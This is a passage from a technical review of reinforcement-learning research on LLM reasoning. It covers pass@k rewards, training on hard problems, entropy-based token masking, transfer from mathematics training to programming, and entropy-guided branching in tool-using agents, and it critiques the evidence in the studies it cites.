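A problem's total weight here is the sum of the absolute advantages of its 32 responses. GRPO gives a problem with half its responses correct about three times as much weight as a problem with only one correct response. Pass@8 training gives the first problem about a third as much weight as the second. It also gives no weight to problems with fewer than eight wrong responses, because every set of eight then contains a correct one. Pass@8 training therefore shifts weight from easy problems to hard ones, but it still gives no signal when every response is wrong.

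The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on puzzles and compared the two rewards. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@k.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary reward | Pass@k reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI 1 (in-domain) | 2.4 / 4.8 | 3.3 / 3.8 | 4.0 / 5.3 |
| Enigmata (in-domain) | 4.8 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 |
| KORBench (OOD) | 36.5 / 45.9 | 37.7 / 45.6 | 47.7 / 63.5 |
| AIME 2025 (OOD) | 4.2 / 15.8 | 5.4 / 19.1 | 7.1 / 22.4 |

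Only the last two rows test transfer. On KORBench, the ten-point gain over ordinary training is large, but KORBench also contains logic puzzles and ciphers, so the shift from Enigmata's puzzles is fairly small. AIME is a clearer change of domain, and the pass@1 gain there is about half a problem out of 30. The pass@k model had also learned more on Enigmata, so better learning of puzzles could explain both gains. The paper's introduction also describes pass@k training as a continuation of ordinary training, so this model may have trained for longer.

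Pass@k training kept entropy higher than ordinary training did. Chen, Qin and colleagues tried raising entropy directly with entropy bonuses of three sizes, but the largest made the model collapse and the other two did worse than pass@k training.

When Qu and colleagues used the pass@k reward on their hard mathematics problems, larger values of k lowered both the average reward and the number of problems solved. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its gradient is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient of p. With k = 8, that factor is 7.9 when p is 0.001 and 0.06 when p is 0.5, so on a mixture of easy and hard problems the reward shifts training towards the hard ones. If every success rate is close to zero, all the problems get nearly the same factor, and the pass@k gradient points in almost the same direction as the ordinary reward's gradient. Qu and colleagues add that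 the pass@k reward narrows the gap between right and wrong responses, which weakens the learning signal from each rare success.

A low starting score doesn't always prevent learning, though. On Enigmata's cryptography puzzles, the 7B model began with a pass@1 of 0.1%. Ordinary training raised it to 1.2%, while pass@k training raised it to 14.0%, and a further round of ordinary training after pass@k training raised it to 96.9%. Enigmata generates many puzzles of each type, and a method that solves one probably solves others, so a rare success can help with all of them. Competition problems have less in common. Whether the model learns may depend as much on whether hard problems share a solution method as on how often it solves them at first.

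### Training on the hardest problems and testing elsewhere

If practice on hard problems builds transferable skills, a model trained on a hard subset should do better outside its training domain than one trained on a more typical selection. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained models on the tenth of a dataset that the models failed most often, and compared the results with training on easy, medium and random tenths. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by 34.2 points with the hard problems, 29.5 with random ones and 3.5 with easy ones.

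The reason seems to be that hard problems produce more groups of rollouts with mixed results, which are the groups useful for training. Rollouts had mixed results on 34% of training steps with the hard problems, 19% with the random ones and 4% with the easy ones, because the model soon solved the easy problems every time. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had more left to learn from every subset, the hard problems beat random ones by only one point. "Hard" in this study means difficult but still solvable, unlike the problems in *POPE*.

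The out-of-distribution test was half of AIME 2025. With eight attempts per question, the model trained on hard problems solved 40.0%, while the starting model and the model trained on randomly chosen problems each solved 33.3%. That difference is one question out of 15, and the test is still in mathematics.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) includes a more useful experiment, because it tests how training on hard mathematics affects performance on code. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on either their full set of mathematics problems or a harder selection. To make the harder selection, they dropped problems that a weak model almost always solved. They also dropped problems that a strong model never solved, because these often had faulty answers. HiTab and MultiHiertt consist of questions about tables.

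| Test | All mathematics | Harder mathematics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (in-domain) | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 |
| AMC (in-domain) | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 |
| AIME 2024 (in-domain) | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

Training on harder problems improved every mathematics score but neither programming score. The loss on HumanEval, a test of short and fairly simple programs, is about 15 of its 164 problems. The table reports each model's best result during the run, but HumanEval accuracy dropped sharply after about 100 steps of training on the harder set. The change on LiveCodeBench is too small to mean much. These results come from one model and apparently one run per condition, but they are direct evidence against the idea that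 training on harder mathematics makes a model better at programming in general.

Studies that train on programming avoid the change of domain. *DRIVE* (2025) reports a small test in which a model was trained on four LiveCodeBench problems with eight rollouts each. Accuracy on one problem stayed at about 12.5% throughout, so *DRIVE* uses many more rollouts for hard problems in a second stage of training.

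Agentic tasks offer another remedy, because a checker can often give partial credit. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the reward is the fraction of checks that the model's work satisfies, and it drops to zero if the model breaks something that worked before. Eight incomplete attempts can then earn different rewards, so the model can learn from a task it has never finished. Scores rose on six outside benchmarks, but this is the effect of training on all 1,700 tasks, not just the hardest ones.

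### Exploring at uncertain tokens

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, tested the entropy mask itself outside mathematics. They trained Qwen3 base models on DAPO-Math-17K, then gave them eight kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym, including sudoku, anagrams and logic problems about liars. EAPO is their method. The mathematics column averages six competition benchmarks.

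| Training | 4B, mathematics | 4B, puzzles (OOD) | 8B, mathematics | 8B, puzzles (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 24.2 | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| GRPO | 24.5 | 29.8 | 26.8 | 38.3 |
| Entropy mask, top 20% | 24.5 | 33.4 | 29.7 | 38.2 |
| EAPO | 31.0 | 34.9 | 34.0 | 43.0 |

At 4B, the mask and GRPO were equal on mathematics, but the mask scored 3.7 points higher on puzzles, so better mathematics can't explain the gain. The original LiveCodeBench comparison lacked this kind of evidence. At 8B, however, the mask gained three points on mathematics and none on puzzles. A real transfer effect should not disappear so easily between two similar models. There was also no random mask for comparison, so even the 4B gain might come from training on fewer tokens.

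EAPO treats successful and failed responses differently. The researchers cut off finished responses to 20 mathematics problems at uncertain or confident passages and had the model continue from there 64 times. For the 4B model's failed responses, 16.3% of continuations from uncertain passages reached the right answer, compared with 7.0% from confident ones. An uncertain point in a failed response may therefore still lead to a correct solution, and punishing the model there could discourage a useful alternative.

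EAPO gives uncertain tokens more weight in successful responses and confident tokens more weight in failed ones. A 4B model trained this way averaged 31.0% on mathematics, compared with 24.5% when all tokens had equal weight and 25.4% when uncertain tokens had more weight in both kinds of response, which is closer to what the entropy mask does. The EAPO model ended training with lower average entropy than models trained with two rival methods that favour uncertain tokens, but it found more distinct ways of solving the problems. Like the mask, EAPO multiplies the response's advantage, which is zero when every rollout in a group fails, so the model still learns nothing from such groups.

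### When a learned strategy does not carry over

A model that has found a good method may not use it on unfamiliar problems. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, studied this with puzzles about strings of digits. The model reads a function's code and an output, and must find inputs that produce that output. One function replaces each digit with its difference from the next digit, and the last digit with its difference from the first. For the output 22, the two input digits must differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 all work.

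A model can work out such answers from the function's rules, which Pang and Wang call derivation, or guess whole strings and check them, which they call enumeration. They used another language model to label the strategy in each response, and its labels matched their own on 96 of 100 samples.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on functions for which several inputs give the same output. Training problems had outputs of four to six digits and required two solutions. The mildest shift from the training problems required three to six solutions, and others used longer outputs, with or without more solutions. The largest shift used functions that change the length of the string.

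On new functions of a familiar kind, the model reached about 90% accuracy and used derivation 85% of the time. On the three harder shifts, it used this good strategy less than 50% of the time and often guessed strings until it ran out of tokens. Accuracy stayed above 80% on the mildest shift but fell to 6% on the largest.

Pang and Wang then replaced half the training problems with ones that have exactly one solution. In one of these, the function reverses the string and adds 1 to each digit, so the output 352 can only come from 142. These problems are less like the test, which asks for several solutions, but each step of the derivation has a definite answer. The table gives averages over three runs on the largest shift.

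| Training | Derivation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Several-solution problems only | 48.3% | 5.3% |
| Half single-solution problems | 93.3% | 21.7% |

The even mixture almost completely restored the derivation strategy, but accuracy stayed low because the model still made mistakes in carrying out the steps. When three quarters of the problems had a single solution, the model used derivation even more often but was less accurate than with the even mixture. It made more calculation errors and sometimes gave too few solutions.

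The researchers also checked simpler explanations. Both models scored 91–92% on the familiar task, so the mixture did not work by improving performance on it. Adding more functions with several solutions did not help, so greater variety is an unlikely cause. The single-solution problems were not clearly harder either, since the mixed run started more slowly but ended with higher training rewards.

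The proposed reason is that single-solution problems make guessing less profitable. With six digits there are a million possible inputs. If 64 of them are correct, a random guess succeeds once in 15,625 tries, but if only one is correct, it succeeds once in a million. For a correct-or-incorrect reward, the ideal advantage of a token is

A = (chance of success after the token) − (chance of success before it)

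A derivation step that rules out most candidates raises the chance of success far more than one failed guess does. GRPO doesn't calculate how much each step changes that chance (the step's advantage), but Pang and Wang show that with large groups, its average update points in the same direction as one based on these advantages. Rewarding only final answers can therefore favour derivation over guessing if the model sometimes succeeds.

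Difficulty can help for the same reason. A shorter token limit and extra restrictions on the digits each made the task harder and increased derivation, but neither matched the even mixture's overall accuracy. So harder problems can improve transfer if they make a general method more rewarding than a shortcut, but difficulty isn't necessary for this and may not be enough.

The results also count against the idea that uncertainty itself produces transfer, since the successful change made each step more certain. Pang and Wang did not vary token entropy directly, so a model might still need some uncertainty to discover derivation. But the important choice may come before any forking token. A simple classifier could predict which strategy the first model would use from its internal state just before it began to reason, and did so more accurately than the function and type of test alone would allow.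 After mixed training, the classifier could do this only once the model had examined the function. A mask that selects uncertain tokens in the written reasoning could therefore miss a choice the model has effectively already made.

The researchers also tested both models on six mathematics benchmarks without training them on mathematics. The starting model averaged 35.1%, the model trained only on problems with several solutions 35.9%, and the mixed model 39.8%. Much of the mixed model's advantage came from small competition sets with one answer per question, and it did slightly worse than the other two on MATH500. A similar change to the training tasks also helped in the box-pushing game Sokoban, although the researchers acknowledge that the game has no clear equivalent of derivation and enumeration.

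## How far training on mathematics transfers to code

Wang and colleagues' baseline on LiveCodeBench, the full-token model, was also trained only on mathematics, and such training can itself raise or lower programming scores by several points. A difference attributed to token selection has to be larger than this ordinary effect, so the size and source of the effect matter.

### The same mathematics problems, two models

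In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which could already follow instructions. Both runs used GRPO with clip-higher for 200 steps, without token masking. The researchers also trained a second copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Separately, they fine-tuned both original models on 40,000 mathematics solutions generated by Qwen3-32B.

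The scores in the table are percentages. CodeContests has 377 competition problems, and the DELTA score is the share of tests passed by programs that simulate bouncing objects. All three programming tests are out of distribution for the models trained only on mathematics.

| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, mathematics RL | Qwen, mathematics and code RL | Qwen, mathematics SFT | Gemma, before | Gemma, mathematics RL | Gemma, mathematics SFT |
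|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| CodeContests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 11.9 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 6.9 |
| DELTA | 11.4 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| AIME 2024 (in-domain) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| AIME 2025 (in-domain) | 14.0 | 25.2 | 31.4 | 48.7 | 17.4 | 21.8 | 23.9 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen's LiveCodeBench score by about six points and left Gemma's almost unchanged. On CodeContests, Qwen improved and Gemma got worse, while on DELTA only Gemma improved. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 out-of-distribution benchmarks, which also included tests of science, planning and reading.

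Model family may not fully explain the difference between Qwen and Gemma. Qwen gained 12 points on average across the four mathematics benchmarks, while Gemma gained only two. Gemma had also already received the kind of training that Qwen lacked, so it probably had less to gain from learning to reason step by step and finish with a clear answer. Using a base version of Gemma would have better isolated the effect of model family.

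Adding the 5,000 programming problems raised scores by 6.6 points on CodeContests but by only 1.4 on LiveCodeBench. The CodeContests test questions come from the validation split of Eurus-2-RL, which also supplied the programming problems for training, so that gain is close to in-distribution. The AIME 2024 score also rose by 13 points, which is a lot for a tenth more data in another subject. Each recipe was run only once, so chance differences between runs could account for some of that rise.

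Getting better at mathematics doesn't reliably make a model better at programming. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's AIME 2024 score to 63.0%, almost twice its score after RL, but cut its LiveCodeBench score by more than a third. Formatting errors may explain some of that loss. Both fine-tuned models scored zero on two other benchmarks, which suggests that they often failed to answer in the required format.

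Training on mathematics also raised code scores more slowly than mathematics scores. According to the curves that Cheng and colleagues fitted to Qwen's mathematics run, each doubling of training steps added about 5.4 points on AIME 2024 and 1.1 on LiveCodeBench. When they continued the run to 350 steps, the curves predicted the later mathematics scores well but the programming scores less reliably.

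### More reliable, but hardly any new problems

Cheng and colleagues also drew 1,024 responses to every CodeContests problem, which shows whether the Qwen model trained on mathematics could solve problems that the base model couldn't.

| Attempts per problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, mathematics RL | Qwen, mathematics and code RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7 | 25.8 | 31.6 |
| 16 | 42.7 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
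| 256 | 57.9 | 58.8 | 56.1 |
| 1,024 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 60.5 |

Training on mathematics raised the score on code by six percentage points with one attempt per problem, and by half a point with 1,024 attempts. In those 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 238 of the 377 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 240. Nearly all of the transfer was therefore greater reliability on problems the base model could already solve.

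The one-attempt gain here is 6.1 points, compared with 2.6 in the earlier table, although the models and problems are the same. The researchers used a slightly higher temperature and a shorter response limit for this test. Sampling settings can evidently change the apparent transfer by several points, which is a reason to distrust small gaps between models from different papers.

Including programming problems in training made the model more accurate on average but reduced the number of problems it could solve. It no longer solved 22 problems that the base model had solved at least once, and it solved 12 that the base model had not. One of the 22 asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first, which makes the sum quick to compute. After training, every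 program the model wrote ran out of time. Checking each pair separately would take about five billion steps, so a model that defaults to this method will fail here even if its code is otherwise correct.

### Fewer strategies per question

That example fits Cheng and colleagues' proposed explanation for their results, that RL mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. To test this, they took 240 questions from six mathematics, science and programming benchmarks and drew 16 responses to each from the Qwen base model and from the version trained on mathematics. A language model described the main method in every response, then grouped the descriptions without being shown which model had produced each response. Two responses counted as using the same strategy if they differed only in notation or mistakes.

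The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78 for the decrease. It fell most on the programming benchmarks. On one LiveCodeBench question, eight of the base model's responses used binary search, six compared pairs with nested loops, and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 of the trained model's responses used binary search.

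In 12.7% of its responses, the trained model used a strategy that the base model hadn't used in 16 attempts at the same question. This doesn't show that the model learned new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. A second set of 16 base model attempts would have shown how often strategies seem new by chance.

Cheng and colleagues turn the idea into a mathematical model in which a response consists of choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. For a new question x′, the probability of choosing strategy z after training is

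P(z | x′) ∝ P₀(z | x′) · ∏ᵢ [ P(z | xᵢ) / P₀(z | xᵢ) ]^cᵢ

P₀ is the probability before training, the product runs over the training questions xᵢ, and cᵢ measures how much the new question's features overlap with those of xᵢ. So a strategy that became more common on similar training questions also becomes more common on the new one.

Suppose RL on a single training question raises the probability that the model derives the answer algebraically from 50% to 80%, and lowers the probability that it searches through all the cases from 50% to 20%. A programming problem has an overlap of 0.5 with that question, and before training the model chose derivation 30% of the time and search 70% of the time on this problem. After training, it chooses derivation about 46% of the time and search 54%. This shift improves the model's performance if only derivation solves the problem within the time limit, but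 makes it worse if the problem has no neat derivation and requires a search.

In the limit of long training with almost no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model uses only the strategies with the most support from the training questions, and keeps its original preferences among them. If none of these strategies works on a new task, performance there collapses. In theory, this risk is greater for SFT, because it supports only the strategies in the example solutions, while RL supports every strategy that earns a reward.

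The theory explains how one set of mathematics problems could help Qwen and hurt Gemma on CodeContests, because the two models start with different preferences and represent questions differently. But the researchers did not measure the overlaps in either model, and they counted strategies only for Qwen. The theory is compatible with either outcome, so it did not predict which model would improve. It also assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can show that reweighting them would be enough to produce these results but can't rule out that RL sometimes teaches a new method.

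Qwen improved on LiveCodeBench and CodeContests while using fewer strategies on programming questions. This is some evidence against the view that models transfer well because they keep several strategies available. The result fits better with Pang and Wang's digit puzzles, where transfer depended on which strategy the training rewarded. Neither study varied token entropy, so high entropy could still help a model find a good strategy early in training.

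### Gains and losses in earlier studies

In 2025, results on transfer from mathematics to code seemed to contradict each other. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia reported clear gains. They started with 7B and 14B models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, then trained them on about 49,000 mathematics problems. On LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025, the same period Wang and colleagues used, the 7B model's score rose from 37.6 to 44.4 and the 14B model's from 53.1 to 58.6. On problems from the following three months, the gains were about half as large (3.5 and 3.0 points).

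A month later, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* introduced Guru, a collection of training problems in six domains. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Training in other domains raised scores on the easier programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, but raised LiveCodeBench scores much less. The pattern was the same for the 7B and 32B models. Scores on logic and table-reading tests hardly improved without training in the same domain.

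The Guru researchers attribute the difference to pretraining. Qwen2.5 had already seen a lot of mathematics, code and science, so RL in one of these areas could bring out abilities in another. This explanation and the CodeContests results at 1,024 attempts both suggest that training on mathematics improves code largely by helping the model make better use of what it already knows.

In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (July 2025), Li, Pan and colleagues concluded more pessimistically that mathematics training often makes models worse at programming. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 problems from DeepScaleR (a general mathematics set), 10,000 Countdown puzzles, or both. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

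| Training | Base, HumanEval | Base, MBPP | Instruct, HumanEval | Instruct, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 64.8 | 82.9 | 62.8 |
| DeepScaleR | 82.0 | 39.2 | 78.1 | 53.6 |
| Countdown | 23.8 | 35.4 | 79.9 | 61.2 |
| Both | 66.5 | 62.0 | 80.5 | 54.4 |

HumanEval and MBPP are both out of distribution, and most scores fell. But a loss of programming ability is a poor explanation for the largest drops. After training on DeepScaleR, the base model gained 12 points on HumanEval and lost 26 on MBPP, although the two benchmarks require similar skills. Adding Countdown to the DeepScaleR training data brought the MBPP score back to 62.0, even though training on Countdown alone had cut it to 35.4.

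The model's response to the test prompts is a more likely cause. The MBPP prompt contained three worked examples and the HumanEval prompt none, and Li and colleagues found elsewhere in the study that a mismatch between training and test prompts can severely lower scores. The instruction-tuned model, which had been trained on more varied prompts, changed much less. Its losses of five and nine points after training on DeepScaleR are better evidence of a real loss of coding ability. Chen, Yang and colleagues, by contrast, saw gains in models that had already learned to reason at length.

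### Is the gain specific to mathematics?

A model's programming score can also rise after mathematics training for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts from different sources, using the same algorithm and number of steps each time. In some runs, a program or a small model checked the final answer. In others, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer.

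| Training prompts | Source of the reward | HumanEval | MBPP | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.5 | 44.1 | 71.6 |
| Competition mathematics | Answer check | 82.9 | 61.1 | 79.8 |
| Questions from many subjects | Answer check | 84.2 | 62.2 | 77.6 |
| Competition mathematics | Reward model | 81.1 | 57.6 | 78.8 |
| Open-ended conversation | Reward model | 82.3 | 56.4 | 79.2 |

Training on mathematics raised the HumanEval score by 24 points, and training on conversation raised it by the same amount. Training on general questions raised it slightly more, although those questions included almost no programming and came mostly from science and engineering, with some from business and history. Most of the gain on these two tests therefore came from something that all the runs shared.

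Yin and colleagues argue that the shared benefit is better reasoning. They checked the errors on MATH500 and found that very few came from badly formatted answers, before or after training. They did not report the same check for programming, where the base model's low starting score leaves more room for such errors. They also did not test LiveCodeBench, so training on mathematics might help more than training on conversation with harder programming problems.

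Mathematics may even be a relatively poor source of transfer. In Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, it ranked among the least transferable of six training domains. With equal amounts of training, questions about tables raised accuracy on simulation tasks by 14.6 points and mathematics raised it by 5.0. The paper proposes a way to estimate transfer during training, based on the approximation

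L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η·(g · h)

Here L is the loss on the other domain, θ is the model's weights, η is the step size, g is the gradient from the current training domain and h is the gradient from the other domain. A step on mathematics should help programming if the two gradients point in similar directions and hurt it if they point in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues chose what to train on next using this measure and how much the model was still learning in each domain. The resulting schedule gave mathematics less weight and beat random sampling from the six domains.

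Transfer can also depend on what the model was trained to do. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) describes models trained on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, whose LiveCodeBench scores stayed about the same when they had one attempt. A model trained on mathematics over four turns with feedback did improve on LiveCodeBench when it could revise its program over several turns, with comments based on the public tests. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), a model was trained to choose the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics made it better at choosing between programs, but training on programs helped much less with mathematics.

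### Which programming problems improve

If mathematics training teaches something useful for code, it should help most on programming problems that are mathematical. To test this, Chen, Yang and colleagues sorted the LiveCodeBench problems by topic, using a language model to label the AtCoder problems, which have no topic labels. Accuracy rose on every topic after mathematics training, and rose most on topics such as counting and combinatorics. Problems about strings, graphs and simulating a process depend more on implementation and data structures, and they gained considerably more from the later training on code.

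*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, which introduced the training method Archer, also reports that mathematics RL improved results on LiveCodeBench, but it disputes the importance of topic. Across individual problems, the gains followed difficulty more closely than subject, and the problems that improved most tended to be ones the base model already solved fairly often. Based on a reading of the responses, the paper concludes that the trained model had acquired no fundamentally new knowledge. Its solutions were better organised, with more attention to edge cases and fewer mistakes in combining earlier steps into a final answer.

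An across-the-board improvement, whatever its cause, can produce much of this pattern. Suppose training doubles the odds of success on every problem. The success rate on a problem that the model solved half the time rises to 67%, a gain of 17 points, while the rate on one it solved 2% of the time rises to just under 4%. The larger gains on moderately easy problems still count against the idea that mathematics training mainly enables models to solve hard programming problems.

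The two explanations are also compatible. The base model might solve mathematical programming problems more often than others, in which case topic and difficulty would both predict the gains. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare mathematical and other problems that were equally hard for the base model, and neither paper reports doing this. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that their finished 7B model solved 30 LiveCodeBench problems that the starting model had failed in 64 attempts, but the finished model had also trained on code.

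Archer's best-known programming results don't measure transfer to code, because both Archer and the GRPO baseline were trained on 6,753 programming problems. Archer raised a 1.5B model's score on the August 2024 to February 2025 problems from 16.7 to 29.4, compared with 26.0 for GRPO. The paper uses the entropy mask of Wang and colleagues as a baseline only in mathematics, where a 4B model averaged 65.0 with the mask and 61.6 with GRPO. This is a larger advantage than most other groups have found in small models.

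### What a LiveCodeBench gain can show

Competition mathematics and competitive programming share a format, both depend on finding a key idea, and many contest programs use counting arguments or number theory. The main differences are that in programming the model must also turn its idea into working code, handle unusual inputs and choose a method that is fast enough. Given the similarities, mathematics training should transfer to competitive programming if it transfers anywhere, yet Gemma gained almost nothing on LiveCodeBench.

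A higher LiveCodeBench score after mathematics training is therefore evidence of transfer to a similar kind of task. It can show that a model reasons more reliably about contest-style problems, even when it must write the answer as code. It is weak evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar tasks in general, and the Qwen model that gained six points on LiveCodeBench gained nothing on DELTA.

The relevant measure of transfer for the masked models is how much more they gained than models trained on all tokens. Ordinary mathematics RL raised LiveCodeBench scores by 0.3 to 6.8 points in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues and of Chen, Yang and colleagues. Jin and colleagues changed scores by more than eight points by varying the training settings. Such differences in settings could easily produce a modest lead for one masked run, so attributing the lead to the mask would require repeated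 runs with matched settings.

Wang and colleagues also tested programming only on a Qwen model. The Gemma results suggest that even if the mask helps Qwen write better programs after mathematics training, it might not help another model family, or might reinforce strategies in it that don't suit programming problems. Testing Qwen and Gemma models trained with and without the mask, with many attempts per problem, would show whether the mask changes which problems the models can solve or only how consistently they solve them.

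## What is known about transfer to agentic tasks

Agentic tasks differ more from competition mathematics than programming contests do, because the model has to act, read the result and act again. It does this through a harness, the software that sends its commands to tools and returns their output. Much of the text in an agent's context therefore comes from outside the model, which affects where the model's token entropy is high.

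### Entropy around tool calls

Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, measured entropy in agents that answered factual questions with a search engine and in agents that did calculations with a Python interpreter. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call. It also tended to rise early in the model's reasoning, but not as high. Search results raised it more than Python output did. The researchers attribute the rise after tool calls to the difference between a tool's output and the model's own reasoning. They attribute the larger effect of search results to their containing more new information than the result of a calculation.

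An entropy mask applied to a tool-using agent would probably keep many of the tokens that follow tool output, and more after searches than after calculations. High entropy at these positions may only reflect the unfamiliar text the model has just received, rather than a choice between two lines of argument.

Over a longer stretch of text, the change in entropy depends on whether the tool call was useful. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the average entropy of the reasoning before and after each tool call, using a language model to judge the quality of the call. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, entropy fell by about 0.025 nats after good calls and rose by about 0.019 after poor ones, averaged over three kinds of task. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern on average, but its entropy hardly changed after good search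 calls. These results are compatible with the sharp rise that Dong, Mao and colleagues found, since entropy can jump for a few dozen tokens and then settle below its earlier level.

Falling entropy doesn't reliably predict a correct final answer. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT in three open-source harnesses. On mathematics and difficult exam questions, entropy often fell after tool output whether the final answer was right or wrong, so a tool can apparently make a model more confident in a mistake. Some long, wrong responses had low entropy throughout. The researchers computed entropy from only the most likely recorded tokens, so their values aren't comparable with those from other studies.

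The harness also affected accuracy. Compared with answering directly without tools, all three harnesses lowered Qwen's scores on five benchmarks, while one of them, ZeroClaw, raised Gemma's scores on all five. An agentic score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. A fair comparison of two training methods has to use the same harness, and a gain in one harness may not appear in another.

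### Branching where the agent is uncertain

Dong, Mao and colleagues used the rise in entropy to decide where an agent should try alternatives during training. Their method, ARPO, works like this:

1. The model starts some complete rollouts for a question, and the algorithm keeps the rest of the rollout budget in reserve. With a budget of 16, starting eight worked best.
2. The algorithm records the entropy of the first few tokens in each rollout.
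3. After each tool call, the model writes a few more tokens. The algorithm measures the change in entropy from the initial level, ΔH, and computes a score P = α + β·ΔH, where α and β are fixed settings.
4. If P is above a threshold, the model continues from that point in several different ways. Otherwise it continues in one.
5. If any of the budget remains at the end, the model uses it for more complete rollouts.

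Branches from the same point share everything up to the tool's output, so any difference in their results comes from what the model did next. If one of two branches succeeds with an advantage of +1 and the other fails with an advantage of −1, the advantages cancel on the shared text, and the update changes only how the model continues. Two ordinary GRPO rollouts may diverge as early as the first sentence, so it is much harder to tell which decision mattered.

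ARPO uses entropy to choose where the model explores, while the entropy mask uses it to choose which tokens the model learns from. Success with ARPO would therefore support exploring at uncertain points, but it wouldn't show that training should ignore low-entropy tokens.

The table compares ARPO with GRPO and with AEPO, a later method by some of the researchers who developed ARPO. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2025) reported the scores in *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization*, for Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 web search questions.

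| Test | 8B, GRPO | 8B, ARPO | 8B, AEPO | 14B, GRPO | 14B, ARPO | 14B, AEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 32.0 | 38.8 | 45.6 | 36.9 | 43.7 | 47.6 |
| WebWalkerQA | 30.0 | 32.0 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.8 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 20.0 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |
| FRAMES | 46.2 | 47.8 | 50.2 | 54.6 | 55.4 | 58.8 |

ARPO beat GRPO on every test. In a separate comparison using Qwen2.5-7B, it also made about half as many tool calls as GRPO during training. But the tests are mainly within the training domain. Although the benchmark questions differ from the training questions, the model answers both by searching the web with the same tools.

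The gains are also less certain than the table suggests. The GAIA scores are consistent with a test of 103 questions, so ARPO's lead there is seven questions at each model size. On WebWalkerQA, the 14B model scored 30.0 with GRPO and 36.0 with ARPO in the original ARPO paper. In the later paper, both scores are higher and ARPO leads by only two points instead of six.

When Li, Wang and colleagues trained the methods themselves, ARPO's advantage mostly disappeared. On five mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.9 with GRPO and 37.9 with ARPO, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 36.4 with GRPO and 37.4 with ARPO. Their agents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, while the original agents used Bing, which may explain some of the difference from the original results.

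Their own method does almost the reverse of ARPO, since it gives extra reward for tool calls that are followed by a drop in entropy. It averaged 42.4 with Qwen and 39.0 with Llama. The Qwen model made about twice as many tool calls as the one trained with GRPO, so part of its gain may come from using tools more.

Dong, Bao and colleagues found that ARPO concentrated its branching on a few rollouts, which could limit its benefit. More than half of the high-entropy tool calls came one after another in the same rollout, and 93.4% of the branches came from one to three rollouts. AEPO therefore multiplies the branching score by 1 − 0.2*l*, where *l* is the number of consecutive high-entropy branches so far. After three in a row, the score is 40% of what it would otherwise have been.

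### Weighting updates by entropy

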